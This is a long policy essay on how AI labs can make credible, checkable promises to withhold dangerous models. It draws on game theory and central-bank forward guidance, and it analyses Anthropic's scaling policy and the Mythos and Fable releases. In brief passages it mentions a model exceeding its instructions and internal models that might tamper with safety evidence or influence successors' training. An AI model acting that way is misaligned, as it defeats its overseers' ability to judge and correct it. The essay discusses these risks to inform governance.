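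Han and colleagues then let developers make a commitment to each other before the race. It takes effect only if both accept. If a developer accepts and then skips precautions, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. The model follows 100 developers that tend to copy the most successful strategies. When the risk is low, most decline the commitment and take risks openly. At intermediate risk, the most common developers are those that commit, keep their word and punish cheats. At high risk, developers take precautions without any agreement. Punishing every developer that skips precautions, even those that promised nothing, works less well because it also suppresses risk-taking that benefits everyone. Some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher just as much.

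These results favour voluntary promises with penalties attached, but they offer little support for a lab binding itself alone. A developer following the strategy that succeeds at intermediate risk is careful only if its partner has also committed, and rushes otherwise. The model also assumes that each developer can see whether its partner cheated in the previous round, which real labs often can't.

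### Time to prepare, and a better hearing

Software companies that use the delay to repair flaws must get the repairs to users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research collection, describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases. If approved partners use a withheld model to find flaws, their published fixes can help attackers who have only a weaker model, so the promise needs to last until users have installed the updates.

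Governments have made less use of the time so far. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it had hoped governments would act once models reached a dangerous level of capability, but that they had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Anthropic could also point to some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish such frameworks.

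Keeping a costly promise also makes a lab's later statements more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites international relations research which found that a state with a reputation for restraint can reassure others more easily. This might matter most when a lab warns of a danger that outsiders can't verify.

Some of the benefit of a promise arises inside the company and may not require the promise to be binding. Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of Anthropic's new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. In his view, the fear of embarrassment was enough to motivate them, and the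 threat of a halt in training caused problems of its own.

### Anthropic's case against binding alone

Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to pause training or delay a release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. An escape clause allowed it to lower those safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge is the most developed case any lab has made against binding itself, and much of it applies to promises to withhold a model.

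The argument starts from the claim that society's risk depends on what all leading developers do, so one company can't make the world safe by making its own models safe. Critics mostly accept this. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. They add that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

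Anthropic also assumes that others would carry on if it stopped. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In the two-lab game, a rival does this if it puts the risk below about a third. It then gains more from a race than from caution on both sides, so no promise can persuade it to hold back. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

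But such statements can also make rivals less willing to hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a lab encourages those who want to press on when it calls cooperation impossible. Williams and Freund expect that some companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals advance, "has not yet arisen".

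According to the policy, if rivals carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a stronger argument against pausing development than against withholding a model. A lab that keeps one model off the market can still study it and train the next. It loses sales, and several years of lost sales could push it out of the leading group, but a few months are less likely to. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from general sale for nine weeks in the spring of 2026, after adopting this argument, and remained a leading lab.

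Anthropic also doubts that a pause would alert anyone. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could not rule out that its models would help people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company which paused on such evidence would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a company still in the lead is in a better position to propose that everyone slow down.

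Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred others to act. They argue that a published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. No lab has tested this with a long pause. But when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it could point to working attacks on real software, and OpenAI reportedly copied its caution. Karnofsky's argument is therefore more convincing for biology, where the evidence is ambiguous, than for hacking, where a lab can demonstrate the danger.

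His last argument is that a binding promise can make it harder for a company to judge its own models honestly. The old policy would have forced a very costly halt if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. A promise to withhold a model until it passes a safety test would put the same pressure on whoever runs the test, which is a reason to give that job to someone who gains nothing from a release.

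Many critics objected less to the decision than to Anthropic having let people think for years that the pledge was firm. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for breaking a promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replies that people need to be able to rely on commitments when conditions are bad, since commitments are easy to keep otherwise. *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay, accepts that unilateral restraint can backfire and concludes that someone outside the company must have the power to stop the company.

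The argument and the replies both allow a limited promise. Anthropic, for example, still promises to delay development and release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the argument and the replies do count against an open-ended promise that the lab can rewrite by itself. Such a promise gives outsiders little to rely on and exposes the lab to criticism when it changes course.

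### The price of lost flexibility

A lab usually knows more about its model than anyone else, and learns more as it keeps testing. A fixed promise prevents it from acting on what it learns. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" for this reason. They make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing if it foresaw the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. He says he has privately written down the circumstances in which he thinks a unilateral pause would be right. That may help Anthropic decide, but a private list can't change what rivals or governments expect.

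Central banks face the same trade-off, because they know things about the economy that the public doesn't but are also tempted to inflate. In 2005 the economists Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe worked out how much freedom society should give such a bank. Under fairly general assumptions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any level below it. The cap should be tighter if the temptation is stronger, and looser if the bank's private information matters more.

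Suppose releasing a model would leave people outside the lab anywhere from $3 billion worse off to $1 billion better off, with every figure equally likely, and only the lab learns the actual figure. The lab adds its own gain from the release, G, and releases the model if the total is positive. If G is $1.8 billion, the lab makes a harmful release 45% of the time, and the average harm is $0.9 billion, so the public's expected loss is about $0.4 billion. A promise never to release the model prevents this loss, but it also blocks the 25% of cases in which the public would have gained an average of $0.5 billion, an expected cost of $0.125 billion. On average, the promise therefore leaves the public about $0.28 billion better off.

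If rivals would catch up in two months, G is only $0.6 billion. A lab left free then makes a harmful release 15% of the time, with an average harm of $0.3 billion, for an expected loss of $0.045 billion. The public is better off without the promise in this case. In this example, the promise benefits the public if G exceeds $1 billion, so the lab should bind itself only when temptation is that high.

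A lab could also copy the cap by promising to limit access to vetted organisations, while remaining free to choose which of them get the model and what they may do with it. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe assume that society can enforce the cap, but a lab's announcement alone does not make its promise enforceable.

### How long withholding buys anything

Withholding a model protects people from its abilities only until someone else offers the same abilities. That protection ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model has them, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

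Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private tests may better indicate how it handles unfamiliar work.

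The cybersecurity gap may also depend on restraint by the developers of open models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights. The model appeared after Epoch's estimate, so Moonshot's restraint can't explain that estimate, but it could keep the gap wide for a while. Another developer might not do the same, and people who download the weights can try to train the ability back in.

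These gaps are all measured from closed models that outsiders could already test, and a withheld model may be ahead of those. If it is two months ahead, a closed rival would match it in about two months and an open-weight model in about five, though matching its hacking ability would take an open-weight model eight to nine. Open models could take longer, because their developers can't copy the outputs of a model they can't use. But if the lab promised to withhold the model for two years, it would spend most of that time unable to sell it while anyone could download one just as capable. A term of several months is easier to justify, with a review at the end in case other developers have been slower than expected.

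The reasoning changes if the lab is withholding the model because of how it behaves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its instructions, and the existence of an equally capable, well-behaved rival model would not make Astra any safer to release. A promise made for this reason should last until the lab has fixed the model's behavior.

A short term also makes the promise easier to keep. The invented lab's temptation starts at $1.8 billion and falls by $300 million for every month it waits, because rivals still catch up on the same date. After a little over three months, the temptation is smaller than the lab's enforcement of $0.8 billion, and concern for its reputation is enough to make it keep the promise. The lab needs another way to bind itself only for the early months, which are also when withholding protects people most.

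### Risks from use inside the lab

A withheld model can still do harm. Anthropic's policy describes how a model used heavily in a company's own research might influence the training of its successors, or tamper with the evidence staff use to judge their safety. People inside the company could also misuse the model, since internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products. The policy recommends that, once models can greatly speed up research, developers have controls strong enough to stop even their own chief executive from misusing them.

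This is a good reason to regulate internal use, but a weak reason to release the model, because the lab would normally keep using it internally afterward. Release does let independent researchers look for faults the lab has missed, but the lab can get much of that benefit by giving selected researchers access. Anthropic has also committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. The commitment covers at least any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, though they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

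The concern about concentrated advantage is harder to address. As with Anthropic's Model 2, rivals may see no reason to slow down if the lab still uses the withheld model in its research. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that governments which fear a foreign lead in AI may develop their own systems more recklessly to keep up, and a competing lab could do the same. In the two-lab game, the promise reassures the rival because it commits the lab to moving more slowly, which a promise not to sell a model does not do. A lab that wants rivals to slow down has to limit its internal use as well, which means giving up much more.

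### Withholding as advertising

When a lab calls a model too dangerous to sell, it also tells customers and investors that it has built something powerful. Safety promises can benefit a lab in other ways too. Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic and its staff used the old policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, because he had expected the policy to help turn such commitments into law.

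A lab can benefit from a promise and still mean it. If customers and employees chose the lab for its restraint and would leave if it broke its word, the publicity has increased R, the reputation it stands to lose, and made the promise more credible. But the lab keeps some of the benefits even if it breaks the promise. Investors' money stays in the company, and a law that legislators dropped doesn't return unless they take it up again. After listing the complaints about version 3.0, Mowshowitz expected that Anthropic would probably get away with it.

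Outsiders should therefore subtract the value of the publicity when they judge how much a lab has given up by withholding a model. A lab that announces a dangerous model, sells access to hundreds of approved companies and releases a filtered version two months later may have given up very little. Publicity is a weaker explanation for withholding the model if the lab keeps refusing sales after the attention has faded and a rival has begun to take its customers.

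## Wording the promise so that it can be checked

A lab wording a promise to withhold a model can learn from central banks, which have long experience of how people interpret public statements about future policy. Economists call these statements forward guidance. By December 2008 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, had cut its main rate almost to zero and could hardly cut it further, but it could still influence borrowing and spending by telling people how long the rate would stay there. The committee first said it expected exceptionally low rates "for some time", then "for an extended period", then until at least mid-2013, and in January 2012 until at least late 2014.

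Investors could take "late 2014" as a prediction or as a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) calls the first kind of guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, and the second Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. In Delphic guidance, the bank describes what it expects to happen and how it will probably respond. In Odyssean guidance, the bank binds itself to a future action. An earlier draft, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012), adds that circumstances will tempt the bank to go back on a commitment, because it has promised to depart from the policy it prefers. By this standard, a lab that promises to withhold a model it has no wish to sell has committed itself to very little.

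### How listeners took the Federal Reserve's statements

The two kinds of guidance can sound almost the same, so Campbell and colleagues studied investors' reactions by measuring how far each statement moved the prices of futures contracts, which reflect the interest rates that investors expect. Some of the movement came from surprise about the current rate and the rest from surprise about its later path. Between February 1994 and June 2007, surprises about the path accounted for 90% of the variation in the rate expected a year ahead, so investors were reacting to more than the day's decision.

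The researchers then looked at unemployment forecasts from about 50 professional forecasters. When a statement raised the expected path of interest rates by one percentage point, their unemployment forecasts for the following three quarters fell by 0.16 to 0.19 points. The forecasts should have risen if forecasters had taken the statement as a commitment to be stricter than the economy required. Instead, they apparently took it as a forecast, and thought the Federal Reserve had seen signs of a stronger economy. The surprises explained no more than 4% of the variation in forecast revisions, though a month brings plenty of other news. For August 2007 to December 2011, which includes the years of near-zero rates, the estimates were too imprecise to show how forecasters read the statements.

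In a second test, Campbell and colleagues estimated a rule that linked the Federal Reserve's interest rate to inflation and unemployment, and measured how early people foresaw departures from it. From 1996 to 2007, people anticipated about 80% of the departures, half of them one quarter ahead and half earlier. The researchers concluded that poor communication need not prevent the Federal Reserve from making commitments. The economist Michael Woodford, commenting on the paper, objected that if the rule described the bank's habits wrongly, the "departures" people foresaw could be the bank's normal behaviour. He thought the bank's rate-setting committee had rarely, if ever, tried to make a commitment.

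Charles Calomiris, the other economist invited to comment, noted that the committee wrote that it "anticipates" low rates and kept the right to change course. If it had raised rates in 2013 after good economic news, nobody could have shown that it had broken its word. He argued that a commitment requires clarity about what the speaker is promising. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, later attributed the forecasters' puzzling reactions entirely to forecast guidance. They left open the possibility that some commitment had also been communicated, since much of the movement in futures prices remained unexplained.

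Mistaking a promise for a forecast can make people do the opposite of what the speaker wants. A promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers should encourage spending now. But when the Fed's committee said it expected rates to stay low at least through late 2014, the New York Times ran the headline "Fed Signals That a Full Recovery Is Years Away", and someone who believes that will spend less. Woodford considered this worse than saying nothing about future rates.

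A lab's rivals could also mistake its promise for a forecast. If a lab promises to withhold a model for six months to get its rivals to slow down, a rival that makes this mistake will conclude that the lab has built something powerful and expects to need six months to make it safe. The rival may then use the time to catch up. The opposite mistake, taking a forecast for a commitment, hurts both the lab and the people who relied on the forecast. When the forecast changes, the lab loses some of its reputation because people think it broke a promise.

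### What Anthropic said about Mythos

In April, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". The verb "plan" makes this a forecast of the company's own conduct, much like the Federal Reserve's "anticipates", and the forecast covers one named model. In the same sentence, Anthropic said its "eventual goal" was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and it then explained that it first needed better safeguards. The announcement gave no date and no measure for deciding which models were Mythos-class. In the system card published the same day, Anthropic more firmly called the withholding a "decision", but a company can also reverse a decision.

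The release of Fable 5 in June was compatible with all of this. Fable 5 was a different model from Mythos Preview and came with new safeguards, and Anthropic had already said that it aimed to widen access to Mythos-class models. Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a documentation page from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, lists it only as a "gated research preview". Anthropic had also updated the forecast a week before the launch, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It said it was working "as quickly as we can" towards general access but had "yet to develop" strong enough safeguards. The same day, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reported that customers would have Mythos-class models within weeks.

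Many readers nevertheless saw a reversal. Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* described Anthropic as "changing course — sort of". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote that the company had "unexpectedly" released a model of the same class. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, carried a BBC report under the headline "Version of AI tool 'too powerful for public' released to public".

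These readers had remembered Anthropic's reason for withholding the model better than its exact words. If the model's abilities were the danger, Anthropic seemed bound to withhold any model that had them. Nolan wrote that the company had judged "Mythos-class models" too dangerous to release, but Anthropic's sentence had named only one model. Fable 5 also had most of what made Mythos Preview valuable. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. It also said that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 when no filter stepped in, which was the case in the great majority of sessions. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), called Fable "the constrained version of Mythos".

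The timing added to the confusion. "Eventual" suggests a long wait, and Anthropic had written in April that defending the world's computer systems "might take years". In its June announcement, Anthropic mentioned its earlier hope of a wider release but left out the sentence about having no plan to release Mythos Preview. Still, a careful reader could have understood the position on the day of the April announcement. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, quoted the whole passage that day and took the restriction as a way to give trusted teams "extra time". Anthropic did not break its word, but its wording let people form very different expectations, and it could have foreseen that most people would hear the short version.

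### How firmly safety frameworks commit labs to stopping

Wording matters in safety frameworks too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't put the required protections in place. Most of the twelve companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause.

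A company that says it "may consider" pausing can't break that promise, because it is also free not to consider it. A company that promises to pause "as appropriate" breaks its word only if it goes ahead when it thinks a pause is appropriate, and outsiders can't see what it thinks. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay a model and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold are firmer, but each company decides for itself whether its condition is met. An outsider who disagreed could dispute the company's judgement but couldn't prove a breach.

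Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so labs could write much firmer commitments by copying what others have already written. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic's score predates the version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause.

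Labs can word a promise precisely when they want to. In April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing, so anyone could check on 6 July whether it had done so. Labs give up far less by keeping a promise to publish than by keeping a promise to stop, which probably explains some of the difference in wording between the two.

Vague wording also weakens the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Even if the fine were certain, it would do little to deter the invented lab from the earlier sections, which stands to gain $1.8 billion by releasing its model.

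### The gaps a draft has to close

Naming the withheld model in the promise is not enough, because a lab can train it a little further and sell it under a new name. The lab can also distil the model, which means training another model, often a smaller and cheaper one, on its outputs. The draft should therefore cover models made from the same weights and models trained largely on the withheld model's output. Those clauses don't cover a successor trained from scratch, so the draft also needs a measure of ability.

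Such a measure exists for hacking. In a test that Willison quotes from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. A threshold of 50 would clearly separate the two. But the draft also has to specify whether testers switch the filters off. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 when its filters are off, yet it made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking with them on. Those tests did not include attempts to get round the filters. Whether the June release went back on the spirit of the April statement depends largely on whether one thinks the statement implied testing with the filters on or off.

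The draft must also list the kinds of access it forbids. Customers can reach a model through a chat window, their own software, a cloud company, or a product that runs on the model without naming it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners through three outside cloud services as well as its own. If the lab wants to remain free to sell a filtered version, it should state that in the promise.

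The promise needs a separate clause on internal use because readers will otherwise assume whatever suits them. If the lab limits internal use to calm rivals, it also has to publish something that lets them judge whether it has kept to the limit.

Exceptions for partners can grow until the promise restricts very little. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and when Anthropic extended it eight weeks later, the company wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations" would probably need the most advanced tools. There may be good reasons for such wide access, but the April sentence did not limit the number of partners. A draft can set a maximum number and restrict what partners may do with the model. It should also specify whether government agencies count towards the maximum, and what the lab will do if a government orders it to give or withdraw access.

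The promise should include a calendar date, because outsiders can't check a promise if they can't tell when it has run out. The Federal Reserve made this change when it first said it expected to keep interest rates low for "some time" and later said through "late 2014." The lab may also need to attach conditions for ending the promise earlier or extending it.

The promise also has to come from someone with the authority to speak for the lab. When Campbell and colleagues studied the Federal Reserve's guidance, they left out speeches by individual officials because they found no objective way to decide which ones counted. A lab's promise raises the same difficulty when the chief executive, the head of product and an anonymous spokesperson describe it differently. The lab can avoid this by naming one signed text as the promise and stating that no interview or blog post changes it.

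Finally, the draft should define what counts as a breach. Someone may steal the weights, or an engineer may open access by mistake for an hour. If the lab hasn't decided beforehand how it will treat such events, it can later excuse a deliberate release as an accident, and critics can accuse it of betrayal over a theft or a mistake.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose the invented lab says of its model M1, "We do not plan to release our most powerful model until we are confident that it is safe." The table replaces each part of that sentence and adds what is missing. The numbers are illustrative. The lab would attach its conditions for an early end as an annex.

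| Original wording | Replacement | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "We" | The company, its subsidiaries and any cloud firm that runs the model for it | A cloud firm offers M1 to its customers |
| "do not plan to release" | will not give outsiders the weights of the model or any use of it, directly or through a product, with or without filters, except as listed below | Someone who is not an approved partner can use it |
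| "our most powerful model" | M1; any model trained from its weights or mainly on its outputs; any other company model that produces 50 or more working attacks on a named test with its filters off | An outside tester finds that a model on sale reaches 50 |
| "until we are confident that it is safe" | before 1 September 2027, unless the conditions in the annex are satisfied sooner | A release before that date without published proof that the conditions hold |
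| Nothing on partners | Up to 60 organisations, including government bodies, may use M1 to find and fix flaws in their own software. The company publishes each name within seven days | A 61st partner, or a user missing from the list |
| Nothing on internal use | Staff may use M1 for research, with at most 10% of the company's computing power. An outside auditor reports the share each month | A missing report, or a share above 10% |
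| Nothing on who speaks | Only this text, signed by the chief executive, states the promise. The company will not loosen it before the end date | A new version with weaker terms |
| Nothing on breaches | Any access outside these terms is a breach, except theft or an error that the company reports within 72 hours and does all it can to stop. If a government orders access, the company discloses this as far as the law allows | Access that the company hid, or left open after discovering it |

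A release like that of Fable 5 would clearly break this promise, because the promise applies with or without filters. If the lab expects to sell a filtered version within months, it should promise to withhold only the unfiltered one, and run the test with the filters on. This promise would be weaker, but customers and rivals would know what to expect, and a filtered release would not look like a change of plan.

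Some of the clauses are easier to check than others. A journalist can discover that a product is on sale, but only someone with access to the lab's records can tell whether the lab trained it on M1's outputs. The lab could also evade an exact numerical limit by tuning a model to produce 49 working attacks, so the outside tester should be free to vary the test without telling the lab beforehand.

The longer text is also harder to remember. In the discussion of Campbell and colleagues' paper, the economist Benjamin Friedman recalled his colleague James Tobin's concern that the best rule for a central bank would take account of many circumstances, but a rule works only if the public can understand it. A lab can put one plain sentence at the top, such as "We will not sell M1, or any model that matches its hacking ability, before September 2027", and leave the exceptions to the full text. That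 sentence must not promise more than the full text does, because most people will judge the lab by it.

Clear wording shortens the period in which outsiders have reason to expect the invented lab to break its promise. Using the same figures as before, if the wording is so vague that there is only a 0.4 chance the world would agree that the lab broke its word, temptation exceeds enforcement for more than four and a half months. If the chance is 0.95, that period is a little under three months.

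## Setting the conditions under which the promise ends

The rewritten promise for M1 runs until 1 September 2027, unless the conditions in its annex hold sooner. An absolute promise to withhold M1 until that date would sound firmer, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it. A rival might publish the weights of an equally capable model before then, and the lab would see little point in continuing to hold M1 back. If outsiders put the chance of this at 20% and expect the lab to respond by releasing M1, the credibility of the absolute promise is at most 80%, however sincere the lab is. A lab that names such an event as a reversal condition, a publicly stated fact that allows it to end the withholding, can keep its promise whether or not the event happens.

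The exit lets outsiders tell an excusable release from a breach. It does not make a release less likely, since M1 still goes on sale in the same 20% of cases. Without the exit, outsiders must either punish a lab for doing something sensible or forgive it, and forgiving it would lead other labs to expect that a good excuse is enough to avoid punishment.

The conditions for ending the promise should be facts that change how much the public benefits from withholding the model. A failed funding round makes the lab more tempted to release the model, but the model is as dangerous as before, so outsiders have no reason to excuse its release.

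### How an escape clause works

In 1989 the economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed that a central bank should follow a simple rule in ordinary times and set it aside after a large shock. Economists call this an escape clause. A policymaker who is tempted to inflate will treat small shocks as large, so in these models leaving the rule carries a fixed penalty, such as lost popularity. After a small shock, the penalty is greater than the gain from leaving.

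Flood and Isard set the same limit for shocks in either direction. Susanne Lohmann pointed out in 1990 that this was inconsistent if the government always wants more employment than the economy would otherwise produce. A lab is also tempted in only one direction, towards release. It should therefore be free to withhold a model for longer than it promised, and need a reason only to release it sooner.

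Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, divides the decision between a government and a central banker. Her mechanism has five steps:

1. The government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and makes it costly, but possible, to override or dismiss the banker.
2. Households and firms know this and set wages and prices accordingly.
3. A shock hits the economy.
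4. The banker chooses the inflation rate. After a small shock, the banker can ignore the government's wishes, because overriding would cost the government more than it would gain. After a large shock, the banker gives way just far enough to leave the government indifferent between accepting and overriding.
5. The government accepts, and never has to pay the cost.

Suppose the government's loss is the square of the gap between the inflation it wants and the inflation it gets, and overriding the banker brings a loss of 4. The banker prefers half the rate that the government wants. After a small shock, the government wants 2%, the banker sets 1%, and the government accepts a loss of 1. After a severe shock, the government wants 10%. A rate of 5% would mean a loss of 25, and the government would override. The banker therefore sets 8%, which brings the loss down to exactly 4.

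A lab could copy this with a cautious release committee that its board can overrule only by accepting a visible penalty. Under heavy pressure, the committee would give more partners access or allow the release of a filtered version before the board stepped in. Outsiders would see concessions but no open conflict, and the lack of conflict wouldn't prove that the board was content to wait.

The penalty for abandoning a commitment depends on who is watching, as Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*. From 1973 Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year and regularly missed it. Each time it explained itself to the unions, banks and economists who followed the figures, and its reputation did not suffer. Voters can impose a heavier penalty, but they can't follow a complicated excuse. Lohmann thinks French voters would have punished their government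 for abandoning its fixed exchange rate, even if it had done so because German unification had made German monetary policy unsuitable for France. Detailed reversal conditions will likewise help a lab only if specialists check them and customers and politicians listen to the specialists.

*Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) raises two serious objections to these models. The first is that nobody can define the triggering event precisely. British law, for example, lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that almost any recession qualifies. The second is that it is implausible that a government can choose exactly how cautious its central banker is and how much it loses by overriding the banker.

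The other objection is that an escape clause can lead people to expect its use, which makes its use more likely. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studies governments that fix their exchange rate but may devalue at a political cost. He measures the harm of each arrangement by how much larger economic shocks would have to be to do equal damage under an ideal, fully believed rule. In one of his examples, a good escape clause leads to devaluation in 13.5% of periods and does harm equal to a 190% increase in the size of shocks. A permanently fixed rate is worse, at 216%. But with the same political cost, people may expect devaluation more often and demand higher wages to protect themselves. Those wages threaten employment, so the government devalues in about 45% of periods, and the harm rises to 265%.

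Something similar could happen to a lab. If rivals expect it to end its promise, they will hurry, and one of them may then release the model that allows the lab to do so. Conditions that other people's expectations can trigger are therefore riskier than conditions that depend on the state of the safeguards.

### Two central banks try numerical conditions

On 12 December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with economic thresholds. It expected to keep its main rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its inflation projection for one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. The guidance was still mostly a forecast, because the rate-setting committee wrote that it "currently anticipates" low rates and would consider other information too.

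Unemployment fell faster than the committee had expected. In December 2013 it added that rates would probably stay low "well past" the 6.5% threshold, and in March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the threshold. The Federal Reserve (2014) said that its intentions had not changed. Janet Yellen, the committee's chair, explained in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014) that the threshold had been useful while unemployment was clearly too high, but that markets could not tell from it what would happen once unemployment fell below 6.5%. She called unemployment probably the best single indicator of the labour market, but not an adequate one on its own. The committee didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

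The Bank of England announced its own version on 7 August 2013. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), its Monetary Policy Committee intended to keep the main interest rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The guidance would lapse if any of three "knockouts" occurred:

- the committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months;
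- the public's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer sufficiently stable;
- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not otherwise contain.

The Bank called 7% a threshold and not a trigger, because reaching it would start a fresh assessment without automatically raising rates. It chose unemployment because the figure is familiar, relatively steady and rarely revised much. The figure also comes from a national survey, not from the committee itself. The knockouts, by contrast, left much to the judgement of the Bank's own committees.

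Unemployment was 7.8% at the time, and reaching the 7% threshold would take about 750,000 more jobs, City A.M. reported in *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. Unemployment fell to 7.1% in the three months to November 2013 and below 7% early in 2014, more than two years ahead of the Bank's forecast. Employment had grown quickly while output per worker stayed weak, so the unemployment rate no longer showed how much room the economy had to grow.

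In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with a looser description of when it would raise rates. It estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of national output, wanted to use this up first, and expected any rises to be gradual. The rate stayed at 0.5% until August 2016, when the Bank cut it.

People disagreed about how well the experiment had worked. Yellen told reporters that her committee considered its thresholds effective. Andrew Filardo and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements reviewed several central banks' guidance in 2014 and found that it had steadied expectations of interest rates over short horizons, but that its other effects were less clear. In June 2014 the British politician Pat McFadden compared the Bank of England to an "unreliable boyfriend" after it had given shifting hints about when rates would rise.

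Neither bank suffered much from choosing a poor unemployment threshold, because both still wanted low rates when unemployment reached it. A lab that has been waiting to sell its model, by contrast, would be tempted to sell as soon as its promise allowed. If the lab chose a measure that improved before the danger had passed, it would be free to sell the model too early.

### Four kinds of condition

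AI companies already write conditions of this sort. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes "if-then commitments," under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must delay release or development until certain protections are in place. A promise to withhold a model likewise needs to say that the lab may release the model once the protections are in place.

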